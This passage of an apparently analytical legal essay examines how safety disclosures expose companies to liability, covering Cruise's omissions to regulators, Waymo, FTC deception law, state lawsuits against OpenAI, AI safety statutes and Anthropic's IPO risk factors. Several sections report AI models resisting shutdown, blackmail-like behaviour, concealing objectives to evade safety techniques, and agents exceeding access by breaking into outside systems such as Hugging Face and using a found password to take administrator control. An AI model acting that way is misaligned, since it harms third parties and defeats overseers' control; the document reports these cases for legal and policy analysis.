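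Companies with better data can look more dangerous in these reports. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that some manufacturers receive detailed data from their vehicles almost immediately after a crash, while others learn of it only if the owner contacts them, and may never learn that the automation was on. The first batch of data, released in June 2022, listed 392 crashes involving driver assistance, of which Tesla reported 273 and Honda 90. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, but Tesla also had many cars on the road using the system, and the reports don't show how much each factor contributed to its total.

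NHTSA doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they operate or how many miles those vehicles drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. The agency warns that it hasn't adjusted the counts for mileage. In its 2026 notice, it declined to start collecting mileage because the order is an early-warning system, not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between technologies.

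NHTSA writes that reports on Level 2 systems have informed "numerous" investigations, which is the purpose of the order. A company that detects more of its crashes therefore gives officials more reasons to look into it. This is decent evidence that disclosure attracts enforcement, though every company named in the order has the same duty to report. The extra exposure comes from good sensors, and a company can't avoid it by choosing to be less candid.

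### What Cruise left out

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had the best-documented failure to report in this field. At about 9:30 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, ran over her and stopped. Its sensors did not detect her underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

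Cruise employees spoke to several agencies the next day. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes a video call with NHTSA in which employees summarized the crash without mentioning the dragging. They tried to play a video that showed it, but technical problems kept that part from playing. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video the same day. Its written report that afternoon was supposed to describe what happened after the crash, but both that report and the October 11 follow-up left out the dragging. NHTSA's *Consent Order* records that Cruise first described the dragging in a required report on November 3.

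Cruise disclosed less to state officials. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video that Cruise showed the state's Department of Motor Vehicles ended when the car first stopped. The department learned about the dragging from another agency and received the longer video on October 13. Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video. The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services, heard about the crash in a phone call that also omitted the dragging, and didn't get the full video until October 19. Five days later, Cruise published a blog post claiming that it had "proactively shared information" with all three agencies. The commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) called that statement misleading.

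Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, later found that employees had meant to rely on the video to show officials the dragging, and that poor internet connections had probably kept some officials from seeing it properly. On this account, Cruise hid the dragging mainly by not pointing it out, but it still faced a criminal charge.

### Which penalties were for the crash

| Consequence | Amount or effect | What it was for |
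|---|---|---|
| Settlement with the pedestrian | $8 million, as reported | The crash |
| Recall, November 2023 | Software update for all 950 cars | The crash |
| DMV suspension, October 2023 | No driverless service in California | Both the crash and the omission |
| Utilities commission penalty, June 2024 | $112,500 | The omission |
| NHTSA consent order, September 2024 | $1.5 million and at least two years of extra reporting | The omission |
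| Criminal fine, November 2024 | $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement | The omission |

Government agencies fined Cruise a total of $2,112,500, all for what it failed to tell officials. The utilities commission's fine was $112,500, the maximum of $7,500 a day for the 15 days Cruise went without giving a full account (Kachwala and Shepardson, 2024). Cruise had first offered $75,000. NHTSA investigated the cars' safety separately, and the consent order expressly left that investigation open. The settlement with the pedestrian, which SFist (2024) put at $8 million, was nearly four times the total fines, and Cruise would probably have owed a similar amount even if it had been candid from the start.

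The suspension did far more damage than any of the payments, but it is harder to classify because the DMV gave two independent grounds for it. The DMV said that the cars were unsafe, because a car that drags an injured person may not respond properly to other accidents, and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Either ground could have justified a suspension, so Cruise might have lost its permit even if it had been honest. An earlier case suggests that candor would have helped. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, the DMV left the permit in place and asked the company to halve its fleet during the investigation, though that crash was also much less gruesome.

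Cruise soon purged its leadership and laid off about a quarter of its staff, Fortune (2024) reported. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. These commercial losses far exceeded the fines, although prosecutors can demand much more when a hidden defect kills people. GM had earlier agreed to forfeit $900 million for failing to disclose a deadly defect in its cars, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges*.

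Cruise did get some credit for disclosing more later. The U.S. Department of Justice's stated reasons for deferring prosecution included the company's internal investigation, its decision to publish the findings and its willingness to share certain privileged documents.

### How regulators treated Waymo

Waymo is a useful comparison because it publishes more than the law requires. Its website reports crash counts along with miles driven, a figure missing from NHTSA's data. According to Waymo's own analysis, its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025, with roughly 90 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had in the same places.

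Federal agencies investigated Waymo despite that record. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 after 22 reports of Waymo cars hitting things such as gates and chains or apparently breaking traffic laws. Waymo recalled the software in about 1,200 vehicles in May 2025, and the agency closed the case that July. NHTSA opened another investigation in October 2025, after a video showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 vehicles in December, but the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that violations had continued after an update meant to fix them. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot impose fines, began its own inquiry in January 2026.

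That same month, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo contacted NHTSA that day and published an account of the crash, saying the car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact. NHTSA opened an investigation within days.

Waymo's voluntary statistics don't appear to have started any of these inquiries. Officials relied on crash reports, videos and complaints, all of which would have existed even if Waymo had published nothing extra. The recalls came without fines, and Waymo kept carrying passengers while officials investigated.

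Openness may not explain the whole difference between the two companies. No Waymo crash among these cases was as bad as the one in San Francisco, and Waymo may have had safer cars. The fairest conclusion is that Waymo's openness did not exempt it from investigation, and that Cruise's omissions led to three penalties that a complete report would have avoided.

Newer federal efforts cover the whole industry, so they would burden a secretive company as much as an open one. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was developing safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* reports that the Transportation Department has also urged developers to stop their vehicles from interfering with police cars, fire trucks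 and ambulances.

### What carries over to language models

No US regulator runs a recall system for language models, and no federal law requires developers to report defects in them. California's SB 53 requires reports of critical safety incidents, but a chatbot that gives one teenager dangerous advice would not normally qualify. Reporting is worthwhile for companies like Shimano and Cruise mainly because they can be penalized for failing to report. A treadmill maker that finds a hazard has to weigh the consequences of reporting it against a penalty of up to $17 million for waiting. A chatbot developer with a similar finding faces no penalty for waiting, so it has much less reason to report if it fears the disclosure will be used against it.

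The duty to be truthful does apply to AI developers. Prosecutors charged Cruise with giving a federal agency a false record in order to influence an investigation, a crime that isn't limited to car companies. A developer could commit it when answering an agency's demand for documents. Cruise's approach to the video is also a warning for developers that publish system cards hundreds of pages long, because giving officials the raw material may not be enough if the accompanying summary leaves out the worst part.

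Any future reporting duty for language models would have the same problem as NHTSA's crash data. If the duty covered only what a company actually knew, it would most burden companies that search their own transcripts, as Anthropic did. The CPSC's rule about what a reasonable company would have known would partly solve this, but regulators would first have to decide how much monitoring is reasonable when it means reading private conversations. They would also need usage figures, which NHTSA chose not to collect. Harmful conversations would be much harder to count than crashes because they may go on for months and leave no physical trace.

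AI models could be cheaper to repair than bicycles. Waymo's recalls were software updates, and a developer that runs a model on its own servers can likewise change it for every user at once. Checking that the repair worked is harder, as the school bus violations showed, because a model can behave well in tests and fail again in a slightly different situation. A recall would hardly work for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot retrieve or update the copies people already have.

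## Consumer protection and AI safety laws: when a safety statement becomes a false one

A developer that describes its product as safer than it is can break consumer protection law, which the FTC and state attorneys general enforce. California's SB 53 adds rules for what large developers say about catastrophic risk, and similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois in January 2027.

### The deception test

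The FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices." In a 1983 policy statement, the FTC divided deception into three elements.

The company must have said, done or left out something in a way that is likely to mislead. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead or that anyone lost money. A company also needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, and if it advertises that tests prove something, it must have tests that prove it.

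The FTC then asks how a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances would understand the claim. If a company aims a claim at teenagers, the agency considers how ordinary teenagers would read it. Vague praise, which lawyers call puffery, is usually allowed because reasonable people don't take it as fact.

The claim must also be material, meaning it is likely to affect what consumers choose or do. The FTC presumes that express claims and claims about health or safety are material.

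These elements make precise claims riskier than vague ones. In 2025 the FTC charged Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, over its claim that the tool was 98 percent accurate. The agency alleged that independent testing had found 53 percent accuracy on general text. Similarly, the agency could test a developer's promise that its chatbot will refuse 99 percent of requests for self-harm instructions, but it would have almost nothing to test if the developer said only that it "takes safety seriously."

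However, the test applies to assurances, and a developer that truthfully reports a 26 percent failure rate hasn't misled anybody. The admission creates legal risk when the developer's advertising claims the opposite, because the system card then helps show that the advertisement was false and that the company knew it. A developer worried about deception claims would gain more from toning down its marketing than from cutting its system card.

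### The same problem with privacy policies

American websites faced a similar choice in the 1990s. No general federal law required them to have a privacy policy, but many posted one voluntarily. The FTC began treating broken promises in those policies as deception, while a website without a policy had no such promise to break. The law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog tell this history in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014). Nearly every company the FTC accused settled, so courts rarely ruled on the cases, and privacy lawyers came to study the settlements as if they were precedents.

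That advantage shrank over time. In 2004 California began requiring commercial websites that collect Californians' personal information to post a privacy policy, which made it illegal for almost any national company to go without one. The FTC also began to consider what consumers would expect, not only what companies had literally promised, as Solove and Hartzog recount. In 2009 it accused Sears of deception over software that tracked nearly everything its users did online. Sears had disclosed the tracking, but only deep in a long license agreement. By the same reasoning, a warning on page 90 of a system card may not make up for a misleading claim on the page where people download the app.

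### Omissions and unfairness

The FTC treats half-truths differently from complete silence. If a developer advertises its chatbot's safety score in short conversations but omits that the safeguards weaken in long ones, the omission makes the advertisement misleading under the FTC's deception test.

Complete silence is harder to treat as deception. In *International Harvester* (1984), a tractor maker had known for years that hot fuel could spray out of the tank when a driver opened the cap, and it had not warned owners effectively. The Commission found that this was not deceptive, because such accidents were so rare that selling the tractors without a warning didn't imply anything false about them. It did find the silence unfair, but it issued no order because the company had by then started warning owners on its own.

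A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. The FTC doesn't need to find a false statement, so a developer that publishes nothing can still violate this part of the law. Disclosure can help the defense, because people can more easily avoid a danger they know about. But weighing injuries against benefits is more work than comparing an advertisement with a test result, and the agency's willingness to use the theory changes with its leadership. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, an AI writing service it had accused of unfairly helping users produce fake reviews.

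Total silence is also impractical for a company that sells to the public, because it has to advertise. A developer that mostly supplies other businesses, or releases models for anyone to download, can say much less to consumers.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first act of deception. It normally obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, and can seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating a 2012 order. Many state attorneys general can seek penalties for a first violation, so their lawsuits can cost a company money sooner.

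### The FTC's 2023 demand to OpenAI

The clearest case of an agency using a system card to guide an investigation is the civil investigative demand that the FTC sent OpenAI, which was reported in July 2023. According to a summary by the law firm FKKS, one request concerned complaints that OpenAI's models had caused any of the harms that the GPT-4 System Card discussed as "safety challenges." OpenAI had published that card in March 2023, and it covered subjects such as false information, privacy, cybersecurity and users' overreliance on the model.

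Another request concerned an incident OpenAI had reported itself, in which a bug showed some users the titles of other people's chats and some payment information. Most of the demand had less to do with disclosures. The FTC asked for advertisements, research on what consumers understood about the products, details of training data, and OpenAI's procedures for preventing false statements about real people. It would probably have requested much of this even if OpenAI had never published a card.

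The card may also have helped start the inquiry. In March 2023 the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, asked the FTC to investigate OpenAI and quoted the card's warnings in its complaint. The FTC hasn't said how much the complaint influenced it.

The agency appears never to have filed charges or announced a settlement as a result of the 2023 demand. In September 2025 it included OpenAI in an inquiry into companion chatbots. The power it used lets it demand information without alleging a violation, as *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) explains. Its investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic came in 2026. OpenAI had more questions to answer in 2023 because of the GPT-4 card, but there is no sign that the card led to a penalty.

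### What the states accuse OpenAI of

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) focuses on consumer protection, though its ten counts also include negligence, product liability and public nuisance. Florida defines deception much as the FTC does, and the state can seek up to $10,000 for each willful violation. A violation is willful if the company should have known that its conduct was deceptive, so published evidence of what the company knew is directly relevant to the fine.

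The deception count contains five main accusations. The complaint doesn't specify which evidence supports which accusation, but for most of the evidence it's obvious.

| What Florida calls deceptive | What the accusation rests on | Main evidence against OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assuring the public that ChatGPT is safe | Marketing, such as a post that it "helps keep teens safe by default," and a web page calling safety core to OpenAI's mission | Deaths, injuries and outside studies |
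| Presenting it as able to handle complex tasks | Marketing, including advertisements about running a farm and a tamale business | Studies of its errors, and fines for lawyers who cited invented cases |
| Giving it human characteristics | The design of the product | Its use of "I" and emotional language |
| Claiming that it goes through adequate safety testing | OpenAI's statements about safety, including its safety framework | Press reports that it tested GPT-4o for one week |
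| Failing to warn of its dangers | Silence | OpenAI's own research, as proof that it knew |

Of Florida's accusations against OpenAI, the one about testing comes closest to being about a safety disclosure, though Florida doesn't accuse the company of publishing a false test result. The complaint contrasts the extensive evaluations described in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework with employees' accounts of how the company rushed GPT-4o to release. A developer without a safety framework would have avoided that comparison, but the employees' accounts would still have been damaging.

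Florida quotes OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 to show that OpenAI knew about the danger. The report acknowledged that the model might respond to unsafe requests by "giving advice on committing crimes." Florida's quotation joins two passages and omits the text between them, where OpenAI explained how it trained the model to behave better. The report proves that OpenAI knew about the problem, but it also shows that OpenAI disclosed the problem publicly, which weakens the accusation that it hid the danger. Florida can reply that parents don't read technical reports, and the Sears case suggests that this is a good answer.

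In the complaint's unfairness count, Florida argues that people couldn't reasonably avoid the harm because OpenAI made no effort to make them aware of it. Clear warnings inside ChatGPT would weaken that argument considerably.

A coalition of attorneys general requested information from OpenAI later that June, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). Eight states filed the October 14 lawsuits: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) compared the complaints and found that the states shared lawyers and that long passages were identical. The eight lawsuits are therefore closer to one decision to sue than to eight independent ones.

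The suits mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, an opinion column for a privacy professionals' association, describes their shared core as the accusation that OpenAI marketed its products as safe while speeding up its safety testing. The complaints focus more on marketing and reputation than on technical documents. Bernard and Hendrix's examples of a false appearance of safety are OpenAI's nonprofit origins, its app's age rating, and an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. Florida's complaint puts that pledge at 20 percent of OpenAI's computing power and alleges that the safety team received 1 to 2 percent. The pledge illustrates the asymmetry most clearly, because a rival that never promised its safety researchers a fixed share can't be accused of withholding it.

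The states also allege that OpenAI failed to adequately disclose known risks, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They want civil penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT operates. Some also want limits on developing self-improving models until OpenAI can show that such models share human values.

OpenAI's own disclosures matter most in the allegations about AI agents that commit computer crimes. The states cite OpenAI's admissions about a July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But OpenAI could hardly have kept the incident quiet, because Hugging Face published its own account. Iowa devotes a separate count to OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

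OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) noted that the allegations might all concern events before August, when the company introduced a version for teenagers, though the states doubt the current product is any safer. The cases are at an early stage, so no court has decided whether these statements were deceptive.

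Other evidence suggests that published safety research is not what draws state attorneys general. Kentucky brought the first state action against an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026), and it sued Character.AI, which has published far less about its models than OpenAI has. Texas has also sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). Most of these accusations resemble the ones that states had made against Meta, which agreed in August 2026 to an $18 billion settlement. After winning that much with arguments about children, addiction and false reassurance, the states' lawyers had good reason to use them against the most popular chatbot.

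### Laws that require a safety framework

Most of SB 53's duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 cover the same companies.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties a year later |
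| Public documents | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | The same, with a more detailed framework | The same, plus a summary and redacted copy of a yearly audit |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Similar fines, plus $1,000 a day for operating without a current disclosure statement |

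Under SB 53, a developer must follow the framework it publishes. It also can't make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, how it manages that risk, or whether it complies with its framework. The law excuses a false statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. It has no similar excuse for failing to follow the framework.

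SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage through routes such as biological weapons, autonomous cyberattacks or a model escaping its developer's control. A false claim that a chatbot is safe for teenagers would normally fall outside the statute, so the state would have to rely on ordinary consumer protection law.

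Like California's privacy policy law in 2004, these laws require companies to publish something, but they do much less to prevent vagueness. SB 53 lists the subjects that a framework must cover, including how the developer sets risk thresholds and chooses safeguards, but the developer decides how demanding its commitments are. A company can be fined for skipping a specific test that it promised to finish before every release, but it will rarely break a promise to test "as appropriate". The fines therefore give developers a reason to write weaker frameworks, although they must publish and justify any material change to an existing framework, and watchdogs would notice if they weakened it.

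From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they followed their frameworks and published the required reports. The auditor must describe material deviations, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the findings. Outsiders will then depend less on developers to admit their own lapses. But the auditor checks procedure, not whether the models are safe, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass easily.

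### When public and confidential accounts disagree

All three laws also require reports that only officials see. SB 53 requires large developers to send California a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Under the RAISE Act, as Pao and colleagues explain, New York will receive incident reports and quarterly risk summaries, the latter confidential, and the law forbids materially false or misleading statements in them. A developer will describe the same models to the public and to several governments, in documents written by different teams for different purposes.

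Accurate reports can still contradict each other when they differ in scope. Pao and colleagues warn that a company's transparency report may describe an incident reporting system for one family of models, while its chief executive tells an audience that the system covers everything built on those models. Anyone comparing the report with the speech could call the speech misleading. The lawyers advise companies to use the same definitions everywhere and to be careful with words like "all" and "every."

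California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta had announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena on September 30. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the press release announcing the case, accuses OpenAI of having "misled and endangered the public" by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of autonomous agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

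The gap between 80 and 27 looks bad, but it doesn't prove deception. OpenAI may have used a broader definition for the investigators than for the public, or discovered more incidents later. The state would have to identify something OpenAI said that was misleading without the missing incidents, such as a suggestion that the list of 27 was complete. Under this doctrine, publishing some incidents carries a risk that publishing none avoids, because a partial list invites people to assume there were no others. A company that publishes none could still mislead people with general assurances about safety.

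OpenAI's alleged candor with investigators also gave the state its comparison. Stonewalling is not a good alternative, though. The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), and the last section described the consequences for Cruise of leaving out the worst part of its crash.

California is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of $2,500 per violation by each defendant. If a court treated each of the 53 or more unpublished incidents as one violation, each of the two defendants would owe about $132,500. Courts can instead count the times a company communicated a misleading message. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants.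 The penalty was $1,250 per violation, and many of the violations were individual brochures and other marketing materials. For a product as widely used as ChatGPT, the method of counting could affect the total far more than the amount per violation.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

SB 53 had been in force for about five weeks when the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking it. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026) reported that the group believed OpenAI had violated the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026 without following its own framework.

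The argument depends on the rating of GPT-5.3-Codex, which Altman said was the first model to reach "high" risk for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. For models at that level, the framework calls for safeguards against misalignment, in which a model deceives its developer or works against it. The Midas Project read OpenAI's system card as showing that the company had gone ahead without those safeguards. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also act independently over long periods. It said it had no firm evidence that this model could. A spokesperson told Fortune that OpenAI was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53."

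The Midas Project has a reasonable case on the wording alone. A company that writes its own rules should expect readers to hold it to the text, and OpenAI could have clarified the requirement before the release instead of after it. But SB 53 doesn't specify how courts should interpret an ambiguous framework, and a judge might accept OpenAI's reading if it was plausible and the company had held it all along.

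Whichever reading is right, OpenAI supplied nearly all the evidence by publishing the framework, the rating and the account of its safeguards. It had chosen the "high" rating as a precaution, without definite proof that the model had reached the threshold. If it had waited for proof and rated the model lower, the watchdog would have had no breach to allege, because the disputed requirement would not have applied. A developer that expects fines for breaking its framework has a reason to give borderline models the lower rating.

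SB 53 does limit that temptation. A developer that knowingly understated a model's rating could be making a false statement about catastrophic risk, and the law protects employees who report such statements to the state. A knowing understatement would be difficult to prove, though, because a borderline rating is a matter of judgment and the good-faith exception protects reasonable mistakes.

California doesn't appear to have taken any public action over the GPT-5.3-Codex release. The state's November lawsuit centers on the July attack on Hugging Face. Even a successful case over the release might cost OpenAI only $1 million per violation, and the company is worth more than $850 billion, according to Florida's complaint. So far the allegation has brought OpenAI bad publicity and shown other developers how closely outsiders will compare a system card with the framework behind it.

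## Securities law: risk warnings to investors

Securities law, which governs what companies tell investors, mostly encourages developers to disclose risks, whereas SB 53 gives them a reason to promise little about safety. Investors can sue if a company leaves a serious risk out of its offering documents, but their case is much weaker if the company clearly warned them about it.

### What a company has to tell investors

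Before a company sells shares to the US public, it files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The main part is the prospectus, in which the company must describe the material factors that make its shares risky, known as risk factors. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that courts should decide whether a possible future event is material by weighing how probable it is and how large it would be. A company may therefore have to warn about a disaster it thinks unlikely.

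Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes a company liable if its registration statement contained a material misstatement when it took effect. The same applies if the statement left out a material fact that the rules required or that investors needed to avoid being misled by the rest. Investors don't have to prove that the company lied or was careless. Directors and underwriters can escape liability by showing that they investigated reasonably, but the company has no such defense.

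An investor can recover damages equal to the price paid for the shares, up to the offer price, minus their value at the time of the suit or, if the investor sold before then, the sale price. The company can subtract any part of the loss that it proves had another cause.

SEC Rule 10b-5 applies more widely. It covers statements that could affect investors, whenever they are made, including those on a company's website. It is also harder for investors to use, because they must show that the company intended to deceive them or, in most courts, was reckless. Part (b) of the rule bans false statements and half-truths, but the Supreme Court unanimously held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that it doesn't ban silence.

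Macquarie stored a high-sulfur fuel oil for its customers. It didn't discuss how a coming international limit on sulfur in shipping fuel might hurt that business. Its stock fell about 41 percent in 2018 after it announced that customers were renting less storage. The Court held that investors can't sue under Rule 10b-5(b) over a pure omission, even of something the SEC's rules required the company to report. They must point to a statement that the omission made misleading. The Court contrasted this with section 11, which does cover omissions of required facts.

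A listed developer that says nothing about a failed safety test is therefore fairly safe from a private suit under Rule 10b-5(b), as long as the failure doesn't contradict anything it has said. The SEC can still enforce its own reporting rules. During a public offering, the same silence can make the company liable for every share it sells.

### Warnings about things that have already happened

A company can also get into legal trouble for warning investors that something *could* happen when it already has, because the warning may be a half-truth. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, has applied this rule to two of the largest technology companies.

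In March 2018 Google discovered that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had let outside app developers see private profile data since 2015. After Google fixed the flaw, its legal and policy staff warned senior executives in a memo that disclosure would probably bring "immediate regulatory interest" and comparisons with Facebook, which was in the middle of the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Google didn't disclose the flaw, and in April and July its parent company, Alphabet, told investors that its risk factors hadn't materially changed. *The Wall Street Journal* revealed the flaw and the memo that October.

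Shareholders sued, and in 2021 the Ninth Circuit allowed the main claims to proceed in *In re Alphabet*. The judges held that a warning that presents risks as purely future can mislead investors if the company doesn't tell them that some may already have come true. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024. Google had settled with its users over Google+ for $7.5 million.

Google's staff were probably right that regulators would have taken an interest. They couldn't know how an early announcement would have affected the share price, and shareholders might have sued over that too. But if Google had announced the flaw after fixing it, shareholders would have had little basis to allege fraud. The memo also did Google a lot of damage, because shareholders could use it to argue that the company had hidden the problem deliberately.

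Facebook warned in its 2016 annual report that improper access to user data could harm its business. By then it knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had improperly obtained such data. Facebook argued that the warning was true because its business hadn't yet suffered. In 2023 a majority of the Ninth Circuit panel rejected that argument because the improper access had already occurred, even if the financial harm hadn't. The Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but dismissed the case in November 2024 without ruling, so the Ninth Circuit's decision stands. Facebook had already settled a similar accusation by the SEC for $100 million in 2019.

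Other courts are more forgiving. In *Bondali v. Yum! Brands* (2015), the Sixth Circuit reasoned that investors read risk factors as warnings about the future, not as reports on the present. A developer based in San Francisco can't count on that view, because the city is in the Ninth Circuit, where Sixth Circuit decisions aren't binding.

### Predictions in a first offering

In 1995, Congress gave companies some protection for their predictions. Under this safe harbor, investors can't win a private suit over a forward-looking statement if the company identified it as one and accompanied it with meaningful warnings. They also can't win unless they prove the company knew the prediction was false. Vague warnings don't qualify, so a company is better protected if it names the specific things that could go wrong.

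The safe harbor excludes initial public offerings, in which companies first sell shares to the public. A company going public has to rely on an older, judge-made doctrine that also protects predictions accompanied by specific warnings but leaves more to the court's judgment. Neither protects statements about the past or present, so a company couldn't use either to defend describing a known incident as a mere possibility. After listing, a developer can use the safe harbor for forecasts in its quarterly reports and earnings calls.

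### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26 for its initial public offering. The filing was therefore subject to section 11 without the statutory safe harbor. Its risk factors run to 69,800 words, about 30 percent of the document (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*). The risk section was longer than the one in a confidential draft that Reuters had seen (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*).

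Much of it resembles what Anthropic had already published about its models.

| Subject | Prospectus | System card and safety posts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic harm | Advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards | Alignment risk from Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is "low", up from "very low" |
| Chemical and biological weapons | The most capable models have shown abilities that could meaningfully help people develop such weapons | Two risk thresholds for these weapons, and safeguards that stop Fable from performing certain biology tasks |
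| Break-ins during cybersecurity tests | Four models reached real systems, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours | Three break-ins in the first account, and a fourth that Anthropic found in August |

The prospectus warns of catastrophe more strongly than the system card does, but Anthropic was describing what more advanced systems might do if safeguards failed, whereas the system card rated the danger from particular models with their safeguards in place. A shareholder would have a better case if the system card were alarming and the prospectus reassuring.

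Almazora described the break-ins as previously undisclosed, but Anthropic had published its account of three of them before the filing. The prospectus disclosed them to investors who may never have read a safety post. In one case, a model found a stored password, used it to take administrator control of another organization's system, changed settings and viewed someone's personal data. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reported that Anthropic told investors it had found no evidence of the models trying to evade oversight.

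Anthropic's lawyers had evidently learned from the cases against Alphabet and Facebook. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". Anthropic also told investors that AI models, including its own, had shown behavior resembling blackmail and had tried to resist shutdown, according to Mills. If it had said only that such things "could" happen, it would have been open to the argument that succeeded against Facebook.

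Some warnings remain hypothetical. Anthropic wrote that advanced systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale", though its models had already taken harmful actions on a small scale. Investors would struggle to call that misleading, because the same document described the incidents. Anthropic also wrote that misaligned behavior in its internal use of Claude could undermine its safety research or let models operate outside its controls. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that warning alongside a more definite one, that models have become better at getting around some safety techniques by concealing their objectives. If internal tests had already shown serious damage to the company's research, Anthropic would need to rewrite the warning about internal use, but there is no public sign that they have.

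Anthropic also updated investors on safety because it had to keep the registration statement accurate until the statement took effect. In an amendment filed on November 2, it wrote that "we may imminently meet" the threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy for AI that dramatically accelerates progress (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Investors may well have learned this before readers of the company's periodic risk reports did. If Anthropic had already met the threshold when the statement took effect, this wording would have been the same kind of mistake as Alphabet's.

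The financial materiality test also led Anthropic to disclose decisions it might otherwise have kept to itself. Almazora reported that the company told investors it had delayed pre-training its next frontier model for more than a month while it improved its protection against theft. Investors care about that pause because it could delay revenue. By the same test, a company worth more than a trillion dollars may not need to mention a chatbot's dangerous answer to one user, however serious it was for that person. Chakravorti complains that the prospectus presents harms only as possible costs to Anthropic.

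### Did Anthropic warn investors enough?

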